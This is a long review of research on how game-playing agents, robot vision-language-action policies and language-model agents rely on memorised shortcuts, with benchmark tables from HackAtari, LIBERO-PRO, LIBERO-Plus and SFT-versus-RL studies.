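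Removing enemies can also remove the agent's source of points. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that she can earn more by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. Agents trained on this reward tend to do so. Without monkeys or falling coconuts, PPO's score dropped from 13,525 to 0. The drop doesn't show that the agent had memorised the screen, since it had learned to score by punching monkeys and there were none left.

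### People on the same versions

To check that the altered games weren't harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online and got usable data from 128 of them. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

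| Altered version | People | PPO | IMPALA | Random play after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −20.6 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 1.0 |
| Boxing: player red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 1.1 |
| Freeway: cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 0.5 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 7.5 |
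| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 126 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: another maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 202 |

Blüml and colleagues compare people and agents by the relative change in score, after subtracting the random floor R of each version:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{\lvert M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}} \rvert}$$

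where M is the player's score. In Pong this gives −85% for PPO and +55% for people, which sounds like a huge difference in ability. But on the altered game people scored only 8.4 points above random play and PPO 5.6, and the uncertainty in the human score easily covers the difference. The people were beginners who lost most of their points on normal Pong too, so they had little to lose. In Boxing they scored below random play on both versions, and the formula still records an improvement of 53%. IMPALA lost three quarters of its Breakout score and still scored seven times as much as the people did.

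The comparison is more convincing in Frostbite and Freeway. In Frostbite, people scored 7,540 points with the ice blocks held still, while PPO scored 9 and DQN 198. In Freeway, five of the six agents did far worse than people once the cars had stopped.

The people also had some advantages. They always played the altered version last, after the most practice, and could keep learning for the whole 15 minutes, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. The Freeway instructions also told them the cars would be stationary. These advantages probably explain some of the improvement in people's scores, but not the collapse in the agents' scores.

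Blüml and colleagues suggest that people may have done worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze because they were tired or because they had learned a safe route that no longer worked. Relying on that old route would be a mild form of the agents' problem.

### Lists of objects instead of pixels

Recolouring a boxer doesn't change its position, so one remedy is to give the agent the objects' positions but not their appearance. Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents, all trained with PPO. One saw binary masks, which show where objects are but not how they look.

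| Change | PPO with pixels | PPO with binary masks |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 |
| River Raid: new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 |
| Boxing: fighters swap places | 99 → 57 | 96 → −65 |
| Freeway: cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: another maze | 7,225 → 357 | 4,227 → 548 |

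The masks protect the agent almost completely against new colours but hardly help with most changes to the game itself. When the fighters in Boxing swap places, the agent given masks does much worse than the one given pixels. The mask agents trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, which may partly explain their lower scores on some of the original games.

Object-based Atari agents cope with colour changes partly because they typically get their objects from OCAtari, a toolkit that reads positions from the game's memory, so recolouring the screen can't affect detection. An agent that had to find the objects in the picture might fail to detect them. Delfosse and colleagues imitated an imperfect detector by hiding objects 5% of the time and adding random errors of about 3 pixels to their positions. Agents trained under these conditions did about as well as before in every game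 except Kangaroo. But these errors were random, whereas a real detector might miss a recoloured object every time. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) replaces OCAtari with a detector that learns from images without labels, which would allow a fairer test.

Giving the agent a list of objects also doesn't prevent it from relying on the wrong one. The SCoBots in Pong had the ball's exact position and still followed the opponent's paddle. But the list made the shortcut easy to see and remove. When Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list, new SCoBots trained without it scored 17.5 on normal Pong, about the same as before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. They won by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach.

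This remedy needs a person who knows which objects matter. In Boxing, SCoBots scored 97.1 with the full list of objects and relations but only 69.0 after the researchers removed what they considered unimportant. Still, SCoBots' performance dropped by about 20% overall, the least of any agent in the larger study, and by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

### Was the agent ever asked to generalise?

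One could object that these tests are unfair, because an agent trained on one version of Pong earns the same reward whether it follows the ball or the opponent's paddle, as with the two rules in the corridor example. If the designers wanted it to follow the ball, they should have trained it on games in which the paddle was misleading.

In the first HackAtari study, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO agents directly on the altered versions, which provides a way to assess this. These agents trained for only 10 million frames, so their scores differ from those above.

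| Altered version | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the altered version | Trained and tested on the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: another maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

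In the first three games, the same algorithm masters the altered version when trained on it. The objection is therefore right about the cause. The agents failed because of what their training contained, not because the altered version was too hard for them. But the tests still show that a high score on the original game is poor evidence that an agent has learned to follow the ball or find its way through a maze.

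In the last two games, a score of zero on the changed versions is weak evidence of shortcuts, because agents that trained without monkeys or barrels also scored zero. They probably never reached the joey or the top of the level, and so never received a reward. Removing the danger makes the game easier for a person but can make it harder for an agent that learns from points.

The objection also applies to the comparison with people, who had years of experience with balls and traffic before they played the games, while the agents started with none. Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents need built-in assumptions like people's, such as that the world consists of objects. Their experiments don't compare this with the alternative of more varied training.

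HackAtari could supply some of that variety, but perhaps not enough. Blüml and colleagues count more than 224 variations across more than 33 games, about seven per game. Users can combine them to make more, but CoinRun agents needed thousands of training levels before they performed as well on unseen levels as on training levels.

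## Robot policies on the LIBERO tasks: replaying trained movements

Robot arms trained to handle objects on a table can fail in much the same way as the Atari agents, although most of them learn by imitating recorded demonstrations and never receive a reward.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the butter and place it in the basket", and outputs arm and gripper movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a large network that relates images to text, and train it further on robot data. Well-known examples are OpenVLA, with about 7.5 billion parameters, and π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, with about 3.3 billion each.

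### Imitation instead of reward

Training adjusts the network to bring its movements closer to the demonstrator's at each moment of a demonstration, so several explanations from the games don't apply. There is no critic to pass level-specific features to the policy, as there was in Ninja, and no discounted return to favour rushing through a familiar level, as there was in CoinRun.

The corridor argument still holds, because two rules that produce the same movements in training also have the same error. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, write the two rules for a robot as

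$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a \mid s, \ell) = \pi\bigl(a \mid g(s, r(\ell))\bigr), \qquad \pi_{\text{lookup}}(a \mid s, \ell) = \pi\bigl(a \mid k(\ell)\bigr)$$

where s is the scene, ℓ the instruction and a the movement. A policy that follows the grounded rule works out which object the instruction refers to, r(ℓ), finds it in the scene, and moves there. A policy that follows the lookup rule picks the most similar instruction from training, k(ℓ), and performs the movement that went with it. If the butter stood in the same place in every demonstration, both rules send the arm to the same spot.

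Imitation may make the problem worse because the policy is trained only on the demonstrators' habits, whereas a reinforcement learning agent tries many actions before its behaviour narrows.

### The LIBERO tasks

LIBERO is a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Most studies use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten. The suites vary the spatial relations between objects (Spatial), the objects themselves (Object), the goal (Goal) and the length of the task (Long), as Feng, Sun and Li explain in *PAIR* (2026). In the Object suite, for example, the arm has to put a particular grocery item in a basket. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies which one to perform. In the other suites, the layout usually identifies the task too.

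The standard test uses the same instructions, objects and surroundings as the demonstrations. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference imperceptible. In effect, researchers were again testing policies on their training levels, of which there were even fewer than the 47 in the Sonic benchmark.

### Moving the objects: LIBERO-PRO

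Zhou and colleagues altered the tasks in five ways. They changed the colour, texture or size of objects, moved objects to new positions, reworded the instruction, asked for a different task, or replaced the surroundings. They then tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, all of which succeed in over 90% of standard episodes.

When objects changed places, OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0%, while π0.5 scored 38% in the Goal suite. All three scored about zero when the task changed, though a fault in how the test delivers instructions may explain part of that result.

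The arm's movements suggest that the policy was replaying movements from training. In one task, the arm had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm reached for the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle had been. Replacing the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" hardly changed the movement either.

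These examples show that the policy didn't check for the right object or need a meaningful instruction. But none of the three situations has a correct action, and the demonstrations never taught the arm to do nothing. The position test is better evidence because the requested object is still on the table and the arm could pick it up.

### Seven kinds of change: LIBERO-Plus

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *LIBERO-Plus*, varying seven aspects of the task. The table shows how many percentage points the models' success rates fell, with averages taken over all ten. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that normally receives images from two cameras, one fixed and one on the robot's wrist.

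| What changed | Average loss | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed camera: distance, position or angle | 62 | 37.4 | 78.5 | 78.4 |
| robot's starting pose | 60 | 59.9 | 51.6 | 87.6 |
| image noise: blur or fog | 40 | 20.4 | 43.9 | 14.8 |
| layout: extra objects or a moved target | 30 | 20.0 | 23.0 | 23.8 |
| lighting: colour, direction or shadows | 30 | 11.3 | 27.1 | 14.6 |
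| wording of the instruction | 25 | 15.6 | 22.1 | 33.2 |
| background: textures of walls and surfaces | 23 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 15.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera lost only 2.8 points when the background changed but 78.5 when the camera moved. Unlike the CoinRun agents, which depended on scenery, this policy seems to depend on geometry. Other models were more sensitive to scenery. The original OpenVLA lost 51 points when the background changed, and WorldVLA lost 65.

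However, moving the camera is an imperfect test of memorisation. It changes which point on the table each point in the image matches, so even a policy that always finds the butter in the image could reach for the wrong spot. The policy would need demonstrations filmed from several angles to learn how image points map to the table. The wrist camera's benefit also has a simple explanation, since this test did not move that camera.

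Failures from a new starting pose are easier to link to replay. The demonstrations record each movement relative to the arm's current position, so an arm that repeated them from a different start would miss its target by about the distance the start had shifted. But the new pose was also unfamiliar, and the drop in performance doesn't show whether replay or unfamiliarity mattered more.

The layout test changes the objects in the scene but not the camera or the robot. Fei and colleagues added objects and moved the target in separate tests. Extra objects barely affected five of the models, including π0, but moving the target made their success drop sharply. These models depended on the target being where it had stood in training.

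A small drop in success after the instruction is reworded can also be misleading, because the policy may be ignoring the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one on the Object suite, where the scene identifies the task. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, because the arm usually carried out the original task.

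RIPT-VLA, one of the ten models, starts from OpenVLA-OFT and then practises the tasks with a form of PPO, earning a reward only for success. It lost 39.2 points when the camera moved and 60.8 with a new starting pose, almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT, so training with reward made little difference to either loss. This fits the corridor argument, since a model practising on the same levels can still succeed either by looking for an object or by going to its usual place.

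Newer models have similar weaknesses. Feng and colleagues report that VLA-Adapter, a 2026 model, succeeds in 97.3% of standard episodes but only 59.1% of those in LIBERO-Plus. It again scores lowest when the camera (36.2%) or the robot's starting pose (37.9%) is changed.

### Where the arm goes

If the arm returns to an object's old position, it may have recognised the scene or associated that position with the object's name. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations in six models by recording where the gripper first closed.

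Suppose the scene comes from the soup task, but the instruction is to pick up the butter, which is also on the table. An arm that relies only on the scene goes to the soup. An arm that relies only on the word "butter" goes to where the butter stood in the demonstrations of the butter task, whatever is there now. An arm that uses the instruction and the scene together goes to the butter.

OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the scene's original target. π0 and its variant π0-FAST went to where the requested object used to be, as did π0.5 in most episodes. A policy can therefore respond to a new instruction without looking for the object.

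π0.5 sometimes did find the object. When the researchers exchanged the requested object with another, it reached the right one in 42 of 200 episodes, while the other five models almost always went to the old place. Inside π0.5, the part of the network that processes an object's name also shifted its attention to the object's new position. (Attention here means the weights that determine how much one part of the network draws on another.)

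Attention, like a saliency map, doesn't show what the network does with the information, so Zhang and colleagues cut connections and watched how the arm moved. The instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes. On the image route, the parts of the network that represent the picture receive information from the instruction and pass it to the part that produces movements. On the direct route, the movement part receives information directly from the instruction.

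| Connections | Moved object reached, out of 200 episodes |
|---|---|
| all intact | 29 |
| image route cut | 0 |
| direct route cut | 64 |

The count is 29 here instead of 42 because it leaves out objects that had moved to another task's training place, where the arm might have gone by repeating a trained movement. The image route helps the arm find the object, while the direct route draws it back to the old place. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route cut. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so the usual test can't reveal the conflict.

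They then adjusted the routes' influence without retraining the model. π0.5 starts with random numbers and turns them into a movement in small steps, each with a direction v. The adjusted direction is

$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

where v_g is the image route's contribution and v_d the direct route's. The researchers estimate each by cutting the route and seeing how v changes. With b set to 1, which removes the direct contribution, and a chosen to strengthen the other, success on the Object suite with exchanged positions rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The model had evidently retained some ability to locate objects, but other information often overrode it.

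Even an arm that goes to the wrong object is using vision, unlike the scripts in Sonic and Atari, which replayed movements blindly. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras, success fell almost to zero. Chen and colleagues found that π0.5 could follow a target that they had moved by 10 cm. When they swapped the target with another object and then moved that object from the target's old place, the arm followed the wrong object in all nine trials. They conclude that the policy picks a familiar movement and then uses vision to steer it.

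The researchers also classified what π0.5 did in 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions. In 69% it performed a familiar task or a mixture of familiar ones, in 27% it followed the new requirement at least approximately, and in 4% its movements had no clear purpose. A second person labelled 117 of the trials and mostly agreed. The researchers chose the alterations to probe this weakness, so 69% isn't an estimate of how often the arm would fail in ordinary use.

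### A score that rewards replay

LIBERO-PRO's overall score is the average over its five kinds of change. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, point out that new object appearances and reworded instructions leave the layout and the task unchanged. An arm that perfectly replayed its training movements could score 100% on those two changes and 0% on the other three, for an overall score of 40%. If it also ignored changes to the surroundings, it would reach 60%.

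The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites. The results for the first three models come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, and RageVLA is Singh and Kanjilal's own system.

| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object appearance | 93 | 91 | 96 | 72 |
| wording of the instruction | 97 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| object positions | 0 | 0 | 21 | 59 |
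| task | 0 | 0 | 1 | 52 |
| surroundings | 68 | 39 | 53 | 86 |
| overall | 52 | 44 | 53 | 72 |

OpenVLA and π0.5 have almost the same overall score, but OpenVLA never succeeded when positions or tasks changed. The rows for positions and tasks are more informative than the average.

Scores in the task row may also be misleading, because LIBERO-PRO writes the new instruction inside the task file, but its usual software reads the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. A policy tested this way receives the old instruction and fails if it follows it. Singh and Kanjilal couldn't establish which leaderboard entries this affects. They cite an independent test of π0.5 in which success on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26% once the policy received the new instruction. That test comes from an online discussion of the software, so it is weaker evidence than a published study.

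The fault doesn't explain the whole collapse. Chen and colleagues corrected it before testing π0.5 and another model, GR00T-N1.7. In every suite, both models still scored at least 42 points lower with exchanged positions or changed tasks than on the standard test.

The fault doesn't affect the position result, and other groups have reproduced it. On the Object suite with swapped positions, π0.5 succeeded in 17% of episodes on the leaderboard, 16.6% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 19.5% in Singh and Kanjilal's.

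### Placing the objects at random

One remedy is to vary the demonstrations, as researchers vary the picture when they train game agents. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on over 20,000 demonstrations with extra objects and altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds, wording and noise. With a moved camera, the new model succeeded 92.8% of the time, compared with 55.6% for an existing version of OpenVLA-OFT. However, the training cameras differed from the test cameras by just 5 degrees, so this test was not very demanding. With a new starting pose, which the researchers hadn't varied in training, the success rate was 30.3%, compared with 21.7% for the existing version.

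They also left the target objects in their original places, because moving them made it hard to generate reliable demonstrations. Singh and Kanjilal get around this by cutting each human demonstration into phases, such as approaching, grasping and placing, and linking each phase to an object. When the object moves, the gripper's path moves with it:

$$\tilde T_{\text{gripper}} = \tilde T_{\text{object}}\,(T_{\text{object}})^{-1}\,T_{\text{gripper}}$$

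Each T describes a position and orientation, and the tilde marks the new scene. If the gripper originally came down on a bottle from the left, it comes down from the same side of the bottle in its new place, turning if the bottle has turned. Short movements connect the phases. A simulator then runs the whole sequence, and the researchers keep it only if the task succeeds.

In most of the generated scenes, objects and furniture appear in random orientations anywhere the arm can work with them. Singh and Kanjilal also move tasks to other LIBERO environments and table surfaces, and add 20 rewordings of each instruction. The resulting training set has 132,610 demonstrations.

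RageVLA also receives a list of objects and their positions, like the object-based Atari agents, but it has to detect the objects in the camera image. On scenes with new layouts, the detector found 99.5% of objects with a typical error of less than 3 mm. The detector learned from exact labels from the simulator, which a physical robot wouldn't have.

RageVLA was better prepared than π0.5 for the leaderboard comparison. Random placement can produce layouts in which two objects have swapped positions, so for RageVLA a swap is a held-out level from a familiar distribution. π0.5 learned from LIBERO's original demonstrations, which never included this kind of change. The comparison fairly tests whether varied placement works, but it can't show that RageVLA's network is better than π0.5's.

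Singh and Kanjilal also moved the target by measured distances in the Object suite. The table gives success rates in percent for shifts along the two directions of the tabletop, leaving out episodes that no policy could complete, for example because the target was out of reach.

| Distance moved | π0.5, x direction | π0.5, y direction | RageVLA, x direction | RageVLA, y direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
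| 7 cm | 91 | 92 | 98 | 99.5 |
| 14 cm | 59.5 | 61 | 88 | 94 |
| 21 cm | 39.5 | 18.5 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| 28 cm | 10.5 | 8 | 86.5 | 55 |
| 35 cm | 0 | 0 | 83 | 52 |

π0.5 gets worse gradually, as one would expect from a policy that can steer a familiar movement a short way but not redirect it across the table.

To check that RageVLA uses its list of object positions, the researchers gave each listed object another object's position and left the camera images unchanged. In the original layouts, where replaying trained movements would have worked, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, which shows that the policy follows the listed positions.

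With more varied data, RageVLA did worse on one kind of change. When objects in the Long suite had new colours, textures or sizes, it succeeded in 45% of episodes, against 92% for π0.5. Singh and Kanjilal think this is because they hadn't varied the objects' appearance.

RageVLA's advantage on changed tasks is also less certain than it appears in the table. Its 52% is twice the 26% that π0.5 scored in the independent test, rather than fifty times as high. It was slightly behind on the Goal and Spatial suites, so its lead comes from the other two.

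RageVLA's results come from its developers' single training run in simulation, and no independent group appears to have repeated them. Singh and Kanjilal didn't test the varied data and the object list separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

### Narrow and fragmented datasets

Many VLAs learn from far more than LIBERO's demonstrations before they practise its tasks, often from Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that the way OXE was assembled encourages shortcuts. Each laboratory tends to record a few tasks in a few rooms from a few camera positions, with little overlap between laboratories, so a policy can use the room to predict which tasks are likely.

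In one of their examples, three policies trained on OXE were instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task found only in another sub-dataset. Presumably the familiar surroundings determined their actions and the instruction had no effect.

Xing and colleagues measure the link between something that matters, such as the task, and something that doesn't, such as the camera's position. For two equally large sub-datasets with no tasks or camera positions in common, the link is

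$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where C is the total variety of tasks and camera positions within the sub-datasets, measured in bits. If each sub-dataset has only one task and one camera position, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the camera position identifies the task perfectly. With four equally common tasks and four equally common camera positions in each, C is 8 and the link falls to one third.

More variety doesn't remove the shortcut entirely, though. In this formula, the camera position always reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from, which is one bit of information. The measure falls because that bit becomes a smaller share of the total information. Removing the link requires overlap between the sub-datasets, such as filming the same tasks from both sets of cameras.

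To test this, the researchers paired one range of camera positions with one set of object positions in LIBERO's Spatial suite, and another range with another set. They trained three policies on these pairings and tested them on the opposite ones. When the training data had little variety, the policies performed the task that had gone with the camera position in training and never succeeded at the one they were given. More variety within each range, or less distance between the ranges, generally weakened this shortcut until the policies began to succeed.

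How the variety is distributed across tasks also matters. When the researchers increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own, one policy's success rate fell to zero, because it could identify each task from the camera position.

### Tests on physical robots

Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with a physical arm and π0. In the training demonstrations, each of two cameras filmed only one task, with its own object and instruction. When the researchers swapped the cameras, π0 often performed the task that the camera had filmed in training, and it succeeded only 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, eliminated the shortcut and raised success with the swapped cameras to 75%. When the researchers instead generated artificial views from the other camera position, success rose to 55%.

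The third object works like an extra level in the corridor example, because the same camera position now goes with more than one task. The researchers never had to film the original two objects from the opposite cameras.

To break the link between an instruction and a place, Chen and colleagues train a policy on pairs of scenes in which the same instruction requires different movements, and include both scenes of a pair in the same update. In simulation, this raised π0.5's average success with exchanged positions from 36% to 59%, and most of the improvement came from the new demonstrations. Adding more of the original demonstrations still left success below the level on the standard test.

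The two scenes in a pair also have to look different. When the researchers first mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image even though the required movement changed. Success on the standard test fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right or shifting the scene avoided this problem.

On a physical UR5e arm, the full method raised success at unseen positions from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40. Each policy compared had 400 demonstrations, so the improvement didn't come from extra data.

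Placing objects randomly during training does not remove other associations. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, taught a small physical arm to rotate a carrot and to place a banana 5 cm further back. The demonstrations varied the objects' positions but always paired each object with the same action. π0.5 and another VLA, OTTER, did both tasks almost perfectly but failed when instructed to rotate the banana. The researchers' own policy, which receives the object's name and the action's name as separate inputs, reliably performed the new combinations.

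## Language-model agents: repeating what worked in the training environment

A large language model can also act as an agent. It reads a description of its situation, writes an action such as "open drawer 2", and then reads what happened. Some models also receive a picture. Unlike the agents in Sonic or CoinRun, language models already have general skills from pretraining on text, so training in one environment can also damage those skills.

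Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to reproduce example responses, much as the robot policies imitate demonstrations. Reinforcement fine-tuning has the model attempt tasks and makes higher-reward responses more likely.

An agent that does well in training and badly somewhere new may be relying on surface cues, as with the colour rule in the corridor. But it may also lack knowledge of how the new environment works, or choose a sensible action and write it in a form the environment doesn't accept. Different tests would expose each cause:

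| Possible cause | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| surface cues | make the cue misleading and keep everything else the same | the agent follows the cue |
| missing knowledge | teach the agent how the environment works, without rewards | success rises |
| unfamiliar action format | translate the agent's actions into accepted commands | success rises without further training |

### Searching a house in the usual order

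In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on expert demonstrations of finding objects in simulated households. They then tested it in unseen households with room layouts similar to those in training but objects in different places. In 84.5% of searches, the agent visited the rooms in an order from its training, rather like the robot arms that reached for an object's old position.

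Over half of the failures occurred in these repeated searches, but that alone doesn't show that repetition caused them. Repeated searches made up about 84.5% of all searches (52.7% plus 31.8%), so they would account for about the same share of failures even if repeating a route made no difference. If the 52.7% failed and the 31.8% succeeded, 62% of the repeated searches failed, but we would need the failure rate of the other searches for comparison.

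Searching in a familiar order can be sensible, since knives are usually in the kitchen in any house, but the agent should change its plan when the drawers turn out to be empty. To measure whether it did, Bae and colleagues used the agent's action probabilities to estimate how likely it considered each location. They calculated the entropy of these estimates, which is high when many places seem equally likely and zero when the agent is certain. In successful searches by the fine-tuned agent, entropy fell by 0.39 on average, and in 41% of them it didn't fall at all. When they added their own search method to the same model, entropy fell by 0.87. The fine-tuned agent therefore seems to have learned less from what it found.

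Their method keeps a list of probabilities b for the possible locations and checks the place that should reduce the entropy H the most:

$$IG(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) \mid a\right]$$

If an object is equally likely to be in any of four places, the entropy is 2 bits. Checking one place finds the object a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three candidates, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The expected information gain is therefore about 0.81 bits, while rechecking a place already found empty gains nothing.

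On the household benchmark ALFWorld, the fine-tuned agent completed 79.3% of tasks in familiar settings and 71.6% in unseen ones. The agent with the search method completed 87.5% and 85.3%, which narrowed the gap from 7.7 points to 2.2. But updating the probabilities did not raise the success rate by itself. In a separate comparison, a version that updated them and then checked the most likely place succeeded 82.4% of the time, against 82.8% for one that never updated them, though the version that updated them needed fewer steps.

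Repetitive searching doesn't prove that an agent has memorised its training. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers had not fine-tuned, produced a distinct sequence of actions in only 21% of runs, even though the households differed.

### New card colours and new cities

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model must combine four card values to make 24. In the navigation task, it follows written directions through city streets. Each task has a text version and one with images. The researchers first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

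Some tests changed only the appearance. The model trained on black cards and was tested on red ones, or trained on routes in New York and was tested in other cities. Other tests changed the rules. Jacks, queens and kings were all worth 10 in training, but 11, 12 and 13 in testing. In navigation, the tests replaced compass directions with turns such as "slightly left".

| Change after training | Before further training | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
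|---|---|---|---|
| card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| city | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |
| card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| directions, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| directions, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The figures are success rates in percent, except in the last two rows, which give the percentage of correct individual steps. Reinforcement learning improved every score, and more SFT lowered every score.

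The card-value test resembles the corridor example. With a king, an 8, a 5 and an ace, the answer in training is 10 + 8 + 5 + 1. When a king is worth 13, that sum no longer works, but (13 − 8) × 5 − 1 does. The prompt always states the current rule, but the rule never changes in training, so a model can ignore that part of the prompt and still answer correctly.

This doesn't explain why reinforcement learning did better than SFT, since both trained on the same fixed rule. One likely reason is that the pretrained model could already follow a written rule to some extent. Reinforcement learning reinforces the model's own successful answers, while SFT trains it to imitate answers someone else wrote, which may overwrite that skill.

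The card-colour result is weaker evidence of memorisation. Black suits didn't indicate the answer in training, so the model had no colour cue to use. More SFT also made the model worse at reading the cards, and SFT never matched reinforcement learning even on the training rule, despite ten more attempts with different settings. Chu and colleagues suggest that, under SFT, the model learned the many words of reasoning in each example at the expense of the few that identified the cards.

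SFT's fall from 16.7% to 11.1% in new cities may be tiny. If these are shares of completed routes, they fit a test of just 18 routes, in which SFT would have completed one fewer route and reinforcement learning eleven more.

After more SFT, the text model got only 1.3% of steps right when the directions changed from compass points to turns. Guessing among the turns should do better than that, so the problem was probably the action format. The model had probably kept answering with compass directions, and may still have known which way to go.

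Reinforcement learning failed without supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first, because the base model's rambling answers couldn't earn rewards. It also failed to restore performance under changed rules when it started from a model with too much SFT. Its advantage depended on a program that checked each answer and let the model try again. On the text card game with changed values, reinforcement learning gained 6.0 points with up to ten checks per problem, but only 0.5 with one.

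### Is supervised fine-tuning to blame?

Later papers question whether the training method is what matters. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tracked models throughout supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and found that their performance on unfamiliar problems peaked and then declined. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss but generally didn't beat the SFT peak. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) describes the same rise and fall, and adds that the recovery lowered accuracy somewhat on familiar problems.

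A comparison that starts after long SFT therefore favours reinforcement learning. But it is hard to stop SFT at the right moment, because accuracy on familiar problems keeps rising even after accuracy on unfamiliar ones starts to fall. A developer would need to test the model on unfamiliar problems to notice the decline.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the failure to training prompts that always used the same instructions. On the card game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, varying the instructions during SFT let models follow new ones without doing worse on the old ones. Varied instructions work like the extra level in the corridor, because a model can no longer succeed by ignoring them. Adding worked reasoning to the examples helped with harder problems, such as larger Sokoban grids. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on these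 tasks.

For models that process images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the generalization gap between SFT and RL.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes* (2026) supports part of the original claim with a simplified theoretical model. Each type of problem has K possible solution methods, and new problems may require a different mix of methods from the training examples. Reinforcement learning copes with any mix, while SFT is sure to cope only if each method it needs has a training probability of at least

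$$p \ge \frac{1}{\log K}$$

With 100 methods, the minimum is about 22%, so at most four methods could meet it. Even a large set of examples can therefore leave most methods without enough coverage.

### Training in one environment and testing in another

Two studies from 2026 use a harder test, training agents in one text environment and then evaluating them in others with different goals and commands. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen models with about 3 and 7 billion parameters in WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft) and BabyAI (a grid world). Larger models may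 behave differently.

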